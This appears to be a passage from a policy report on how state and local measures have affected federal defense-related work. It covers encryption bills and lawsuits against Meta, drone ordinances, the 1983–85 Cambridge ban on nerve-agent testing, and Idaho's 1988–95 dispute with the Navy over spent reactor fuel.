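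The federal bill stalled, as the state proposals had. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists its last action as a referral to a House subcommittee on February 29, 2016. Lieu's side tried again in 2021, but that version also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB3520* (2021). The state proposals therefore failed without federal preemption. The 2016 bill might also have had a legal weakness, because it set no federal standard for phone makers to replace the state rules it would have preempted.

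Unlike Lieu, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, wanted law enforcement and intelligence agencies to have access to encrypted information with a warrant, and in 2016 they were drafting a bill to provide it. A state decryption rule would have conflicted with Lieu's policy but fit theirs, so it is hard to say that such a rule would have obstructed a settled national interest.

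### Florida's near miss

Later state proposals have concentrated on children's messages, which often use end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it. In February 2025 Florida State Senator Blaise Ingoglia filed a bill on minors' social media accounts. An early version would have banned end-to-end encryption on those accounts, but Ingoglia dropped the ban because it would have created unintended security problems, Pluribus News reported. The replacement required platforms to provide a way to decrypt messages when police obtained a warrant or subpoena. It also gave parents access to all of a child's messages and barred children from using disappearing messages.

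The replacement did not remove the security problem, because a platform that must be able to decrypt a child's messages has to keep a way into them. The Senate still passed it 34–3 on April 24, which shows that decryption bills do not always die in committee. The House withdrew it from consideration on May 3, less than two months before it was due to take effect, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 868* (2025). A House version with a later effective date died on the calendar in June, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 743* (2025).

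### Court orders without a new law

A state can also ask a court to restrict encryption under laws written for other purposes. On February 20, 2024, two months after Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, Nevada asked for an order stopping the company from using it for Nevadans under 18. The state argued that Meta had violated a law on deceptive trade practices by misleading the public about the danger to children.

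The judge, Joanna Kishner, ruled almost 29 months later, on July 9, 2026. In the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), Kishner found that Nevada would probably succeed on some of its claims about misleading statements. The order bars Meta from making false statements or omissions about the safety of encryption for young Nevadans. But Kishner refused to make Meta turn the encryption off, because the law prohibits deceiving customers about a product, not selling it honestly. The refusal was provisional, and the state could ask again. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026) put the trial in early 2028. The trial may never take place, because a proposed settlement would end suits against Meta by every state except New Mexico and Florida, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen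 social media addiction suit with US states*.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading consumers. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance. The judgment, published by New Mexico Courts (2026), cites earlier nuisance cases about a junkyard, a horse corral and a dance hall. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change how its platforms treat children.

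New Mexico had asked the court to prohibit end-to-end encryption for users under 18. Meta had already announced that it would drop the feature from Instagram, where it was optional, so Judge Biedscheid ordered only that it stay off for five years (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, 2026). The order did not affect encryption on Facebook or WhatsApp, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta said it would appeal. PBS News reported that the new safety measures applied only to children in the state (*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

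The New Mexico order affected a dual-use technology but did not concern defense work. Meta told Instagram users who wanted encrypted messages to use WhatsApp, so they still had a workaround. The more immediate threat to encryption at the end of 2026 was again federal. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) warned that Congress might pass the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child sexual abuse material. Mullin argued that the bill endangered the privacy and security of everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Senator Josh Hawley had announced in July that it was part of the Senate's version of a must-pass defense bill.

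### Drones over Newton and water for the NSA

The division of authority is clearer for drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may fly, where and how high, because aircraft cross city and state lines and a pilot cannot follow a different altitude rule in every town. States and cities keep their usual powers over trespass, privacy and the conduct of their own police. Disputes arise when a city's privacy rule in effect regulates flight.

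In December 2016, Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that required drone owners to register with the city and prohibited flights below 400 feet over private property without the landowner's permission. Flights over city property needed permission at any height. Since the FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, the two flight restrictions came close to a ban on flying in Newton. Michael Singer, a resident certified to fly small drones, sued. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal judge held that federal law preempted the registration requirement, both flight restrictions, and a rule requiring operators to keep their drones in sight. Singer had not challenged the rest of the ordinance, including its limits on using drones for surveillance, so it stayed in effect.

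The rules that the judge struck down had lasted about nine months. They could have hindered a defense contractor that wanted to test a small drone over Newton, but Singer's suit was about civilian flying, and a contractor could have run the test in a neighboring town. Charlottesville, Virginia, had even less power over military drones. In February 2013 its city council passed a resolution that endorsed a two-year moratorium on drones in the state and promised restraint in the city's own drone use, but it could not ground anyone else's aircraft.

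In 2014, after disclosures about the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, a Utah legislator introduced a bill to stop the state's public bodies from assisting the agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had built a large data center in Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City, and relied on Bluffdale for water to cool its computers. The bill would have barred the city from supplying that water, but it did not pass. If it had, the NSA would have needed another source of water or another way to cool its machines, and the resulting delay could have been measured. The federal government would probably also have sued. A state may decline to lend its police to a federal program, but denying one federal agency a utility that everyone else can buy looks much more like discrimination against the federal government.

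### Whether a failed bill can still deter

A bill can affect decisions while it is pending. Phone makers plan products long before they sell them, and one that feared New York's rule in 2015 might have postponed a security feature without telling anyone. California's experience suggests that companies sometimes act before a rule takes effect. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring phones made after July 1, 2015, to have a "kill switch" that lets owners disable stolen phones. According to the technology companies that opposed Cooper's bill, many manufacturers had already added kill switches by 2014, and thefts fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. But police had also asked for the switches, so the law may not have been why manufacturers added them.

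Meta's reason for dropping encryption on Instagram is harder to establish. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, attributed the decision to the state's lawsuit, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG says Meta dropping Instagram encryption amid child-safety trial* (2026). Meta said that few people used the feature. The announcement came days before the jury trial ended, and Raghavan and colleagues thought the timing was significant because the feature brought Meta little benefit and a lot of trouble in court. Torrez and Meta each had an obvious interest in whether the lawsuit got credit. Both may be partly right, because a company gives up a little-used feature more readily when it is also a legal liability.

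Meta, by contrast, kept end-to-end encryption on Messenger, which it said regularly serves more than a billion people, throughout the 29 months in which Nevada's request was pending. Google does not seem to have been deterred either. In April 2016, ten months after Titone introduced the New York bill, the California committee's staff expected the latest version of Android to encrypt phones by default. These examples make it unlikely that a pending state restriction usually drives encryption out of a major product. They do not rule out smaller losses, or losses among smaller companies that cannot afford years of litigation.

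Companies' public warnings, like the weapons makers' lobbying against nuclear-free zones, are weak evidence of harm. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* reported that Meta had said New Mexico's demands were so burdensome that it might have to withdraw its apps. Torrez called the threat a PR stunt. Internal records would be much better evidence, especially a dated product plan, written before the company began lobbying, that names the bill as the reason for a change.

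Comparing phones with laptops could also help, because the New York and California bills covered smartphones but not laptops. If the bills deterred phone makers, encryption should have advanced more slowly on phones than on laptops while the bills were pending, and caught up after they died. Comparing states would be less useful for phones, since companies generally design a phone for the whole country. Drone companies can choose their test sites, so for drones it would make sense to compare the number of test flights in states with and without a pending bill. To show that a failed bill slowed defense work, the comparison would have to include something the Pentagon was waiting for, such as bids on a contract for secure phones or the delivery dates of a drone it had ordered.

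## A city ban that stopped Pentagon research: nerve agents in Cambridge, 1983–1985

None of the failed bills stopped defense work, but a health regulation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. In 1985 it ended nerve agent tests that Arthur D. Little, a research and consulting company, was conducting for the Defense Department. The dates of the stoppage are known almost to the day, but much less is known about what happened to the research afterwards.

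The company had signed contracts with the department in June 1982 and September 1983 to test small quantities of chemical weapons. It spent about $1 million building the Levins Laboratory beside a highway in North Cambridge, within several hundred feet of shops and houses. There it tested the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX, which can kill in tiny doses, and the blister agents mustard and lewisite, which burn the skin. Testing began in the fall of 1983, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), or in January 1984, according to the Associated Press' *Lab's Nerve Gas Research Halted by Court Ruling*. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that the company said the work would help the United States defend itself against chemical attack and develop protective clothing.

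City councilors learned of the laboratory late. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge*, the company had informed safety officials in Cambridge and two neighboring towns, but they had all agreed not to tell the towns' political leaders. Officials in Arlington, one of the neighboring towns, told their leaders anyway, and the news spread. In October 1983, shortly before Cambridge voted on the nuclear weapons ban that Draper was fighting, the councilors questioned a company vice president for two hours and complained that they had no control over the work. Cambridge had strict rules for genetic engineering research but none for toxic chemicals.

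### From the first ban to the state's highest court

On February 13, 1984, the council ordered the city manager to tell the company that a 90-day moratorium on the tests was city policy (City of Cambridge, 1984). A month later the council voted for a ban. On March 13 the city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, issued a regulation banning the testing, storage, transport and disposal of the five agents anywhere in Cambridge, and ordered the company to stop. The regulation was to last until a scientific committee and an outside consultant had studied the danger and he had reviewed their findings.

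The company sued on March 16 and soon won a court order that kept the city from enforcing the ban. The company argued that obeying the ban would force it to break laws on the treatment of federal property, as Schmidt reported in *City Seeks Delay On Nerve Gas Ruling*. In April it added that the Supremacy Clause left the city no power over a federally sponsored project. Judge Joseph Mitchell kept the ban on hold, so the tests could continue while the city gathered evidence. Both studies were complete by September, and on September 18 Chalfen reissued the ban nearly word for word.

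In December another judge, Robert Hallisey, rejected the Supremacy Clause argument that had helped the company in April. He left the order protecting the tests in place until he could decide whether the ban was reasonable. The council had just voted unanimously to urge the company to stop the tests voluntarily, but the company continued them.

Hallisey upheld the ban in a judgment entered on February 27, 1985, and the company suspended the tests that day. He then refused to let the tests resume during the appeal, according to *The Harvard Crimson*'s *Judge Orders Cambridge Lab to Halt Nerve Gas Research Despite Appeals*. But an addendum to the decision encouraged a higher court to reverse it because of how the city had adopted the ban, according to Winslow's *Community, Company Clash Over Nerve Gas Testing*.

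On March 15, Chief Justice John Greaney of the state appeals court granted the company a stay, which suspends a judgment until an appeal is decided. Greaney expected the city to win but saw "no real risk" in letting the tests continue briefly, according to Winslow's *Court Allows Local Laboratory To Resume Nerve Gas Testing*. The stay required the laboratory to use no more than 100 milliliters of the agents at once.

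The state's highest court upheld the ban on August 1, 1985, and ended the stay. By early November the company had removed the agents from Cambridge, according to *Yes To Question 1*, a Harvard Crimson editorial published the day before a city election.

The election included a question on the tests, though the result could no longer change anything. Voters probably supported the ban, but the published count is unreliable. The Harvard Crimson's *Results from 1985 City Election* (1985) printed 3,459 votes for letting the tests continue and 8,952 against, a total roughly 10,000 votes lower than for each of the other two questions. The editorial had instead described a yes vote as endorsing the ban. If the newspaper dropped a digit and 13,459 people voted yes to the ban, it won 60 percent, and the total fits the turnout of 24,381 in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Either reading gives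 the ban a majority, consistent with a telephone poll of 215 voters just before the election. The Harvard Crimson's *Will the Referenda Pass?* (1985) reported that 64 percent of them supported the ban and 24 percent opposed it.

### How dangerous the tests were

State health inspectors visited the laboratory on November 2, 1983, and found "excellent safety practices", according to Schmidt, in *Nerve Gas Research Complies With Mass. Safety Standards*. The nerve agents were to travel in sealed 10-milliliter vials, packed in cans with enough absorbent material to soak up a spill. Staff would have to shower and change before leaving the room where they used the agents, and the laboratory could hold only half a liter at a time. D. Reid Weedon, a senior vice president, told residents that a puff of gas released outside the building would not kill any member of the public. Weedon also said that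 the 14 American laboratories testing nerve agents had reported several accidents but no deaths.

The city's scientific advisory committee was less reassured. It considered what would happen if a small explosion let half a liter of nerve agent escape through a broken window on a summer day. The Harvard Crimson (1984) described how the cloud would pass a highway, a motel, a bowling alley, a playground and a disco, reaching several hundred people within minutes. The committee estimated that a fatal dose could travel three tenths of a mile. Its worst case was 40 deaths, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Court Upholds City Nerve Gas Ban*. The committee thought such an accident unlikely but concluded that the benefits of the research did not justify a lethal risk to the public. It opposed testing in the quantities the company used, and most of its members opposed any such work in Cambridge.

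A senior member of the outside consulting firm called a release "very unlikely but not impossible", and the company's own director of health and safety agreed. The consulting firm declined to say whether the hazard was acceptable, because that depended on what other risks people ran and whether they had chosen them. The two sides therefore differed little over the odds of an accident, but they disagreed about how many people it might kill and whether residents should have to bear the risk for research they had not been told about.

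Edmund Crouch, a Harvard physicist on the committee, thought the danger was easy to exaggerate. In December 1984, a week after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed about 2,000 people by early counts, he said an accident at the laboratory would be nowhere near as bad, because a victim would have to stand in a narrow stream of the gas for several minutes. The city's water purification plant, 100 yards away, held several tons of chlorine, and Crouch thought a large release of it could resemble the Bhopal disaster. But he also doubted that anyone could warn the public in time if the nerve agents escaped.

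The committee's estimates had a serious weakness because the studies assumed much larger quantities of the agents than the company had promised to use. The company was partly to blame, since the committee had repeatedly asked it for a worst-case analysis and never got one.

### Why federal law did not displace the ban

Arthur D. Little made three arguments from federal law, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected all of them. The broadest was that the Constitution gives the federal government power over war and defense, so no city may interfere with a Pentagon research program. Chief Justice Hennessey agreed about the federal power but held that a local rule is valid if its effect on defense is only "speculative and indirect". The court saw nothing to suggest that a densely populated city was uniquely suited to research on chemical weapons, and the Pentagon was free to do it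 elsewhere. The company warned that other cities would copy the ban until there was nowhere left to work. The court answered that only one other city was known to have considered the matter, and that the Pentagon could use its own bases.

The company also relied on acts of Congress that authorized the Pentagon to do research and restricted the transport, open-air testing and disposal of chemical weapons. None of these acts required anyone to test nerve agents in Cambridge or encouraged private companies to do such research. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act aims to encourage wide participation in atomic energy. The only provision that limited how the company could conduct its tests restricted the use of human subjects. The court thought this was much too little to show that Congress had left no room for local rules.

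The company's argument from its contracts had the most factual support. The court accepted that the company could not both carry out the contracts and obey the city. The city had argued that there was no conflict because the contracts required the company to follow local law, but the court found nothing to show that the parties had meant to include rules made after they signed. The company's argument still failed because only federal law prevails over local law, and the justices could find no authority for treating a contract as federal law just because the government had signed it. If contracts counted as federal law, the Pentagon could exempt any contractor from local health rules by signing one. The court also noted, citing the 1943 milk-price decision later used in *Hencely*, that contractors generally lack the government's immunity.

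Arthur D. Little, the only company using the agents in Cambridge, argued that the city had passed judgment on one business and owed it a hearing. The court replied that the regulation would bind any other laboratory too. In an earlier case, it had upheld another city's ban on painting trucks and said the rule would be valid even if it affected only one person. The Cambridge ban named chemicals rather than a customer, unlike California's law on Santa Susana and Washington's on Hanford, which singled out federal sites. That distinction is weak when the chemicals are weapons, and Justice Neil Lynch pointed out in dissent that no other user was likely.

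Lynch dissented only on whether the ban was reasonable, not on federal law. Under Massachusetts precedent, the company had to show that there was no conceivable ground for the rule, which was nearly impossible once a scientific committee had called the risk unacceptable. Lynch wanted the city to produce substantial evidence. The city had banned the tests before studying them. Its manager's letter naming the committee members (Healy, 1984) is dated March 26, thirteen days after the ban. Lynch added that Chalfen could have written the company's promised limit on quantities into the regulation. Greaney's stay had allowed the tests on much the same terms for four and a half months. A limit would probably not have satisfied the committee members who opposed any testing, but it would have let the research continue at a lower risk.

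### What stopped, and for how long

Cambridge's regulation stopped the Pentagon's tests for at least 16 of the 506 days between the first ban, on March 13, 1984, and the high court's decision. That suspension lasted from February 27 to March 15, 1985. The ban was also enforceable for at least three days in March 1984, before the company sued, but it is unclear whether the laboratory stopped work then. On nearly all the other days a court order protected the tests, much as the grace period in Oakland's ordinance protected weapons work there.

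After August 1, 1985, nothing protected the testing from the city's ban. About three months into the stoppage, the editorial reported that the nerve agents were gone, and a Harvard Crimson article in February 1986 still described the testing as discontinued. The defense work had stopped twice, first for about two weeks and then for good at that site.

It is unclear whether the lost research could have been done elsewhere. The company said moving the tests to a remote area would cost too much and that it might give them up. The Pentagon had more options. A member of the city's committee said the Pentagon had awarded 18 contracts for nerve agent research in two years, and a company called Geomet was doing similar work in Gaithersburg, Maryland. But those laboratories may not have had the staff or equipment to take on more, and Geomet's neighbors were also protesting, because its laboratory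 was within 600 feet of an elementary school.

There appears to be no public record of whether anyone finished Arthur D. Little's contracts, or when, so there is no proof that stopping the work delayed chemical defense. If, for example, another laboratory had taken over the remaining tests within three months and the Army did not need the results for a year, there would have been no delay. If a new protective suit had been waiting for the results and no other laboratory could produce them, the delay might have been years. The contracts' due dates and the final reports, if they survive, would show which case was closer to the truth.

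The court's opinion is weak evidence that the delay was small. The company had a strong reason to show that national defense would suffer, and the justices found only speculation about this in the record. But they were deciding whether federal law displaced the ban, and would have had no reason to look into the Pentagon's schedule unless the company raised it. The company may not have known the schedule.

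The ban cost the company money. Lynch wrote that it had essentially wasted the $1 million spent on the laboratory, which the company had built with the city's knowledge and approval. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the laboratory also handled other highly toxic materials that the ban did not cover.

There is less evidence that the ban drove the company away. In March 1985 a company spokesperson, Alma Triner, said it had considered leaving Cambridge. By February 1986 the company was showing its property to possible buyers, including Harvard, but it said it had no plans to move and was considering an expansion on the same site. Its representatives would not say whether they feared more city regulation.

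## Idaho and the Navy's spent reactor fuel, 1988–1995

Unlike the Cambridge dispute, the Navy's dispute with Idaho left at least part of a public schedule against which to measure a delay. In July 1995, two years after a federal judge banned shipments of spent reactor fuel to Idaho, the Navy forecast which work would be late and how much labor its shipyards would lose. The outcome for the most important ship in that forecast, the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, can be dated.

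### Why the Navy needed Idaho

A nuclear-powered ship runs for years on one load of uranium fuel. When the fuel is spent, a shipyard either replaces it (refueling) or, if the ship is retiring, removes it (defueling). Both jobs leave the yard with highly radioactive spent fuel. Since the 1950s the Navy had sent this fuel to the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, a federal site of about 900 square miles in eastern Idaho. By early 1995 the Navy had made about 600 shipments, according to High Country News (1995). The Spokesman-Review reported that no other site in the country was certified to store the fuel.

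Engineers in Idaho examined the Navy's spent fuel for research, and a facility called the Chem Plant reprocessed it to recover enriched uranium. In April 1992 the Energy Department, which owned the laboratory, announced that it would stop reprocessing because the country needed much less enriched uranium after the Cold War. The fuel would now stay in storage indefinitely above the Snake River aquifer, a major source of Idaho's drinking and irrigation water.

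### The governor's roadblocks

Idaho's dispute with the Energy Department began over plutonium-contaminated waste, not the Navy's spent fuel. The department had been sending the waste to its Idaho laboratory from Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, and had promised to move it on to a permanent repository in New Mexico. On October 20, 1988, after the department postponed the repository's opening, Governor Cecil Andrus ordered the state police to stop the waste at the border. One boxcar had already reached Blackfoot, Idaho. Three days later it was on its way back to Colorado, according to the Los Angeles Times.

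*The Uranium Trail Fades* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's official history, reports that Andrus, a former cabinet secretary, believed that Washington "reacts only to crises" and had set out to create one. The tactic worked because the Energy Department honored the closure instead of suing, leaving Rocky Flats with waste it could no longer send to Idaho.

Andrus had less success when he tried again. In 1990 he learned that the laboratory planned to store fuel from Fort St. Vrain, a civilian power reactor in Colorado, and again threatened to use the police. The federal government and the utility that owned the reactor sued in February 1991. Temporary injunctions kept the fuel out until September, when the Ninth Circuit ruled for them and Andrus's roadblock was held unconstitutional.

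Idaho then argued that the Energy Department needed a state air-quality permit. In the fall of 1991, after at least two shipments had arrived, District Judge Edward Lodge halted the rest until the department obtained one. State officials said this could take six months to a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Halts Nuclear Waste Shipments*. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in 1992, but the utility had not waited for the ruling because it wanted to convert the plant to natural gas. It put up a storage building beside the reactor and kept the fuel there, so nearly all of the fuel stayed out of Idaho even though the state lost both arguments on appeal.

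### The suit that succeeded

At first Andrus did not challenge the Navy's fuel shipments, because he considered them a matter of national security and the Chem Plant had traditionally reprocessed the fuel. He changed his mind when reprocessing ended, because he thought the Navy now wanted to use Idaho as a dump. In October 1992 Idaho asked to expand its counterclaim in the Fort St. Vrain case to cover all spent fuel sent to the laboratory.

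Idaho based this claim on the National Environmental Policy Act, arguing that the Energy Department had never properly studied the environmental effects of bringing the fuel to the state. The department replied that the act did not apply to the Navy's shipments because they had begun before it took effect in 1970. Judge Harold Ryan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected that defense on June 28, 1993, in *Public Service Co. of Colorado v. Andrus*. The amount of fuel coming to the laboratory was due to more than double over the next decade, and the department now planned to store it instead of reprocessing it. Ryan held that these changes required a new study.

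Ryan also found that the one study the department had done, on the Fort St. Vrain fuel, was superficial. The department had given its consultant two weeks to draft the study and told it to write a finding of no significant impact before the study was complete. The consultant complied but objected in a letter. Ryan barred any more spent fuel from entering the laboratory until the department had completed an environmental impact statement for the whole site and the court had resolved any challenges to it.

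Before issuing the injunction, Ryan had to weigh the harm it might do to the Navy against the danger of more shipments. Some of that danger came from the laboratory itself, where one storage pool was 12 years past its design life and inspectors had found "gross corrosion" of the fuel and the equipment holding it. The Energy Department insisted that the Navy's fuel had nowhere else to go, but Richard Guida, an official in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, conceded under questioning that shipyards could keep the fuel in containers while the department did the study. Idaho also showed that the laboratory had a large backlog of naval fuel to examine, and that engineers had already designed the new fuel for ships due for refueling in the next two to three years.

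Ryan concluded that the Navy's program "will not be seriously disrupted". That finding is weaker evidence of no delay than it sounds, because one remedy he had in mind was rescheduling refuelings. A judge may reasonably find a later refueling acceptable, but it is still a delay if the ship returns to the fleet late.

The Energy Department's earlier conduct probably made the Navy's case harder to win. The department had told the court that Idaho was the only possible place for the Colorado fuel, although the utility had already applied to store it at the reactor. Ryan learned of the application only through Idaho's efforts. He wrote that he therefore had little faith in the department's claim that the rest of the fuel had nowhere else to go.

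The roadblock had failed in court, but this suit succeeded because Idaho was enforcing a federal statute. Congress could have prevented the stoppage by exempting the Navy from environmental review, but preempting every state rule on nuclear waste would have left Idaho's claim intact.

### Nineteen containers, then eight more

Within weeks, Congress was considering a proposal to exempt the Navy and the Energy Department from environmental review of their activities at the laboratory. The Senate Armed Services Committee heard testimony on the proposal on July 28, 1993, and Andrus testified against it. Most of the committee's members were reluctant to second-guess a federal judge, according to Environment Hawai'i's *Spent Submarine Reactor Fuel To Be Kept at Pearl Harbor 'Til 1995* (1993), so the parties came under pressure to negotiate.

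They announced a deal on August 9. The Navy had planned to send 64 containers to Idaho by mid-1995, but the deal allowed 19. Eight were to come from two shipyards that were ending nuclear work, five from the carrier *Enterprise*, two from attack submarines and two from a federal laboratory in New York. The last two were to come from submarines at or near yards in Washington State and New England. In return, the federal government agreed not to appeal the injunction or ask Congress to override it. The Navy could send more only if the secretary of defense certified that the ban threatened national security and either the governor or the court agreed.

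The Navy said that the deal would cause no loss of "ship availability". A spokesperson for the Pearl Harbor shipyard, where two full containers already stood between the drydocks, said that work there would continue as planned through mid-1995. By the Navy's account, therefore, a 70 percent cut in shipments would not delay any ships for the first two years, because the yards could store the fuel.

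That workaround would not last indefinitely, because a yard needs empty containers to unload a ship's reactor, and each unloading would leave it with fewer. The deal's stated reason for sending the last two of the 19 containers to Idaho was to free containers and keep warships from being stuck in the yard with spent fuel aboard. So the Navy could have been honest both in 1993, when it said no ship would be late, and in 1995, when it warned that several soon would be.

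In November 1994 the Navy asked to send eight more containers, and Andrus refused. His successor, Phil Batt, accepted them in January 1995 because he expected a court or Congress to side with the Navy anyway. The decision was unpopular, and on February 7 Batt declared that Idaho was "no longer available". Admiral Bruce DeMars, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, replied three days later that the law would have to decide, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Navy Seems Determined To Send Waste To Idaho*. Even if the Navy made every shipment it had permission to make, 37 of the 64 containers would miss the original schedule.

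### The ban continues

The Energy Department finished its impact statement on April 28, 1995, and concluded that the laboratory could safely take about 1,950 more shipments from all sources. Idaho told the court on May 17 that the statement was inadequate. Two days later Judge Lodge, who had taken over the case after Ryan's death, ordered the ban to continue until he settled the matter.

On June 15 the government asked Lodge, on national security grounds, to let 12 Navy shipments through that month. The Navy then arranged to have a special train ready at Newport News, Virginia, with six of the 12 before Idaho had responded to its appeal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho, Feds Still Slugging It Out Over N-Waste*. The other six were at Puget Sound.

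Lodge refused on June 27. He wrote that, without more time to study the record, he considered the risk of irreparable damage from the shipments greater than the risk to national security that the government claimed. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge Rejects Nuclear Shipment Demand* reported that the timing also annoyed him. The Navy had waited almost four weeks to challenge his May order, then wanted to give Idaho two days to respond and him two days to rule. Idaho accused the Navy of concealing how much fuel it could store at its own sites. Lodge declined to accept the Navy's claim on such short notice, though he did not find it false, and promised a decision on the impact statement by October 1.

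The government also argued that the ban had already expired. The 1993 deal, as the court finally entered it that December, kept the injunction in force "unless and until" the Energy Department issued a decision based on the required impact statement. The department had issued such a decision on June 1. In the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Pub. Serv. Co. of Colorado v. Batt* on September 28, 1995, Judge William Canby rejected this reading because it would let the government end the ban by publishing any study, however flawed. The original injunction was still in force, and the court had no new order to review.

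Judge Arthur Alarcon dissented because he thought Idaho had agreed to the June 1 expiration in exchange for the government's promise not to appeal. The deal's wording gives his view some support. If he was right, the last four and a half months of the ban came from a misreading of the deal, although the study might still have been unlawful.

### The Navy's forecast

DeMars set out the consequences in a letter to Representative Norman Sisisky of Virginia on July 7, 1995, which Harper (1995) described in The Virginian-Pilot. The Navy warned that it might have to delay maintenance on at least five submarines and a cruiser. The work at risk of delay possibly included defueling two cruisers, the *Bainbridge* and the *Mississippi*, at Norfolk Naval Shipyard. A shipyard spokesperson said that if the ban lasted through 1996, the delays could lead to the loss of more than 650 work-years, each equal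 to one employee's work for a year.

The most serious warning concerned the *Nimitz*, which was due to dock at Newport News in 1998 for its midlife refueling. A shipyard can need up to three years to prepare for a refueling, including planning for the fuel it will remove. DeMars said preparations were already late and the docking might be at risk. "The nature of these impacts threatens national security," he wrote.

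Robert Pollard, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had served on Navy nuclear submarines and worked for the federal nuclear regulator. He doubted that national security was at risk, saying the Navy made that claim every time someone blocked it. He said the Navy would find a place for the fuel if the need was great enough, and he suspected that it wanted to frighten Congress into spending more on nuclear waste.

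The Navy had made do before, as in 1993. But its search for other interim storage was, in DeMars's words, "a multi-year process", so the search could not have helped much in 1996. DeMars also threatened to move the Navy's fuel-examination facility and its 1,000 jobs out of Idaho. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that the move would be unreasonable and too expensive, which suggests that the Navy depended on Idaho more than Pollard acknowledged.

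### What happened to the ships

The ban ended in October 1995, more than 14 months earlier than the 650 work-year estimate assumed. Idaho, the Navy and the Energy Department signed a settlement on October 16, and a shipment left three days later. The Spokesman-Review reported that six railcars of fuel left Newport News soon afterward to clear the way for the *Nimitz*.

The *Nimitz* entered the yard in May 1998, the year the Navy had planned. That was about 31 months after the settlement. Preparation could take three years, so the yard either did not need the full time or made up what it had lost. The docking may have slipped by a few months within 1998, because the forecast gave only the year, but the delay DeMars feared did not push it into 1999.

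The overhaul took several months longer than the planned 33, as Schank, Arena and colleagues (2002) found in *Planning and Executing the Refueling and Complex Overhaul of the USS Nimitz*, a RAND study for the Navy. They attributed the delay to repeated changes in the budget and the work, and to a four-month strike. Planning and management problems were most apparent in repairs and upgrades unrelated to the reactors. Anyone who compared only the planned and actual completion dates could easily have blamed Idaho for a delay that had other causes.

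There is much less evidence about the other ships. The Navy's public warnings did not name the five submarines, and there seems to be no published comparison of their planned and actual dates. Some of their maintenance may have slipped in the summer of 1995, when DeMars said the Navy was already "suffering impacts". Norfolk expected a cruiser for defueling in October, the month the ban ended, so that ship probably did not have to wait long. A late defueling also harms the fleet less than a late refueling, because the ship is retiring, but it may still idle workers or occupy a dock that another ship needs.

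The ban most clearly disrupted fuel shipments. It lasted more than 27 months, with exceptions for at most 27 containers. The best-documented ship had no measured delay in starting its refueling. This does not prove that the Navy exaggerated, because its labor forecast assumed the ban would continue through 1996, and Idaho settled before anyone could test that forecast. If the ban had lasted another year while the yards kept filling their containers, much of the predicted harm could have occurred.

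### The bargain of October 1995

By the fall, both sides had reason to settle. The Navy was running out of ways to store spent fuel at its shipyards. Batt had the courts on his side for the moment, but Egelko reported in *Appeals Court Blocks N-Waste Shipments* that bills in both houses of Congress would have forced Idaho to take the fuel. Batt feared that Congress was about to override the court, which might have left Idaho with the fuel and nothing in return.

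Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement* (1995), the Navy could send up to 24 containers of spent fuel to Idaho during the rest of 1995 and 36 in 1996. The limit then fell to 20 a year, applied as a three-year average from 2001. The higher early limits let the Navy clear its backlog. Through 2035, it could send a total of no more than 575 containers and 55 metric tons of fuel.

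The cap on total shipments is stricter than the yearly limits. If the Navy used its full allowance through 2000, it would have 435 shipments left for the next 35 years, or about 12 a year. Even so, 575 shipments over four decades is close to the roughly 600 the Navy had made since the 1950s, so Idaho had capped the traffic without cutting it much below its historical pace.

In exchange, the Energy Department promised to remove all spent fuel from Idaho by January 1, 2035, except fuel kept for testing. If it missed the deadline, the federal government would owe the state $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year. The payments depend on Congress appropriating the money, so they are not guaranteed.

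The agreement also let Idaho impose a more immediate sanction by stopping fuel shipments. It could stop the Energy Department's shipments if the department missed a deadline, and the Navy's if the Navy broke its obligations. Because the two sanctions were separate, the department's failure to clean up its waste would not by itself strand fuel at the Navy's shipyards. If a court blocked the Navy's shipments in another case, all the federal promises to Idaho would be suspended until the order ended, which gave the state a reason to defend shipments it had spent years opposing.

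News reports and official documents give several totals for the shipments, mostly because they cover different periods and kinds of fuel.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 64 | Navy containers planned from mid-1993 to mid-1995 |
| 19 | Navy containers allowed by the August 1993 deal |
| 8 | Additional Navy containers that Batt accepted in January 1995 |
| 12 | Urgent Navy shipments that Lodge refused in June 1995 |
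| About 1,950 | Shipments from all sources proposed in the 1995 impact statement |
| 575 | Navy shipments allowed by the settlement through 2035 |
| 1,135 | Shipments from all sources allowed by the settlement, according to Idaho |

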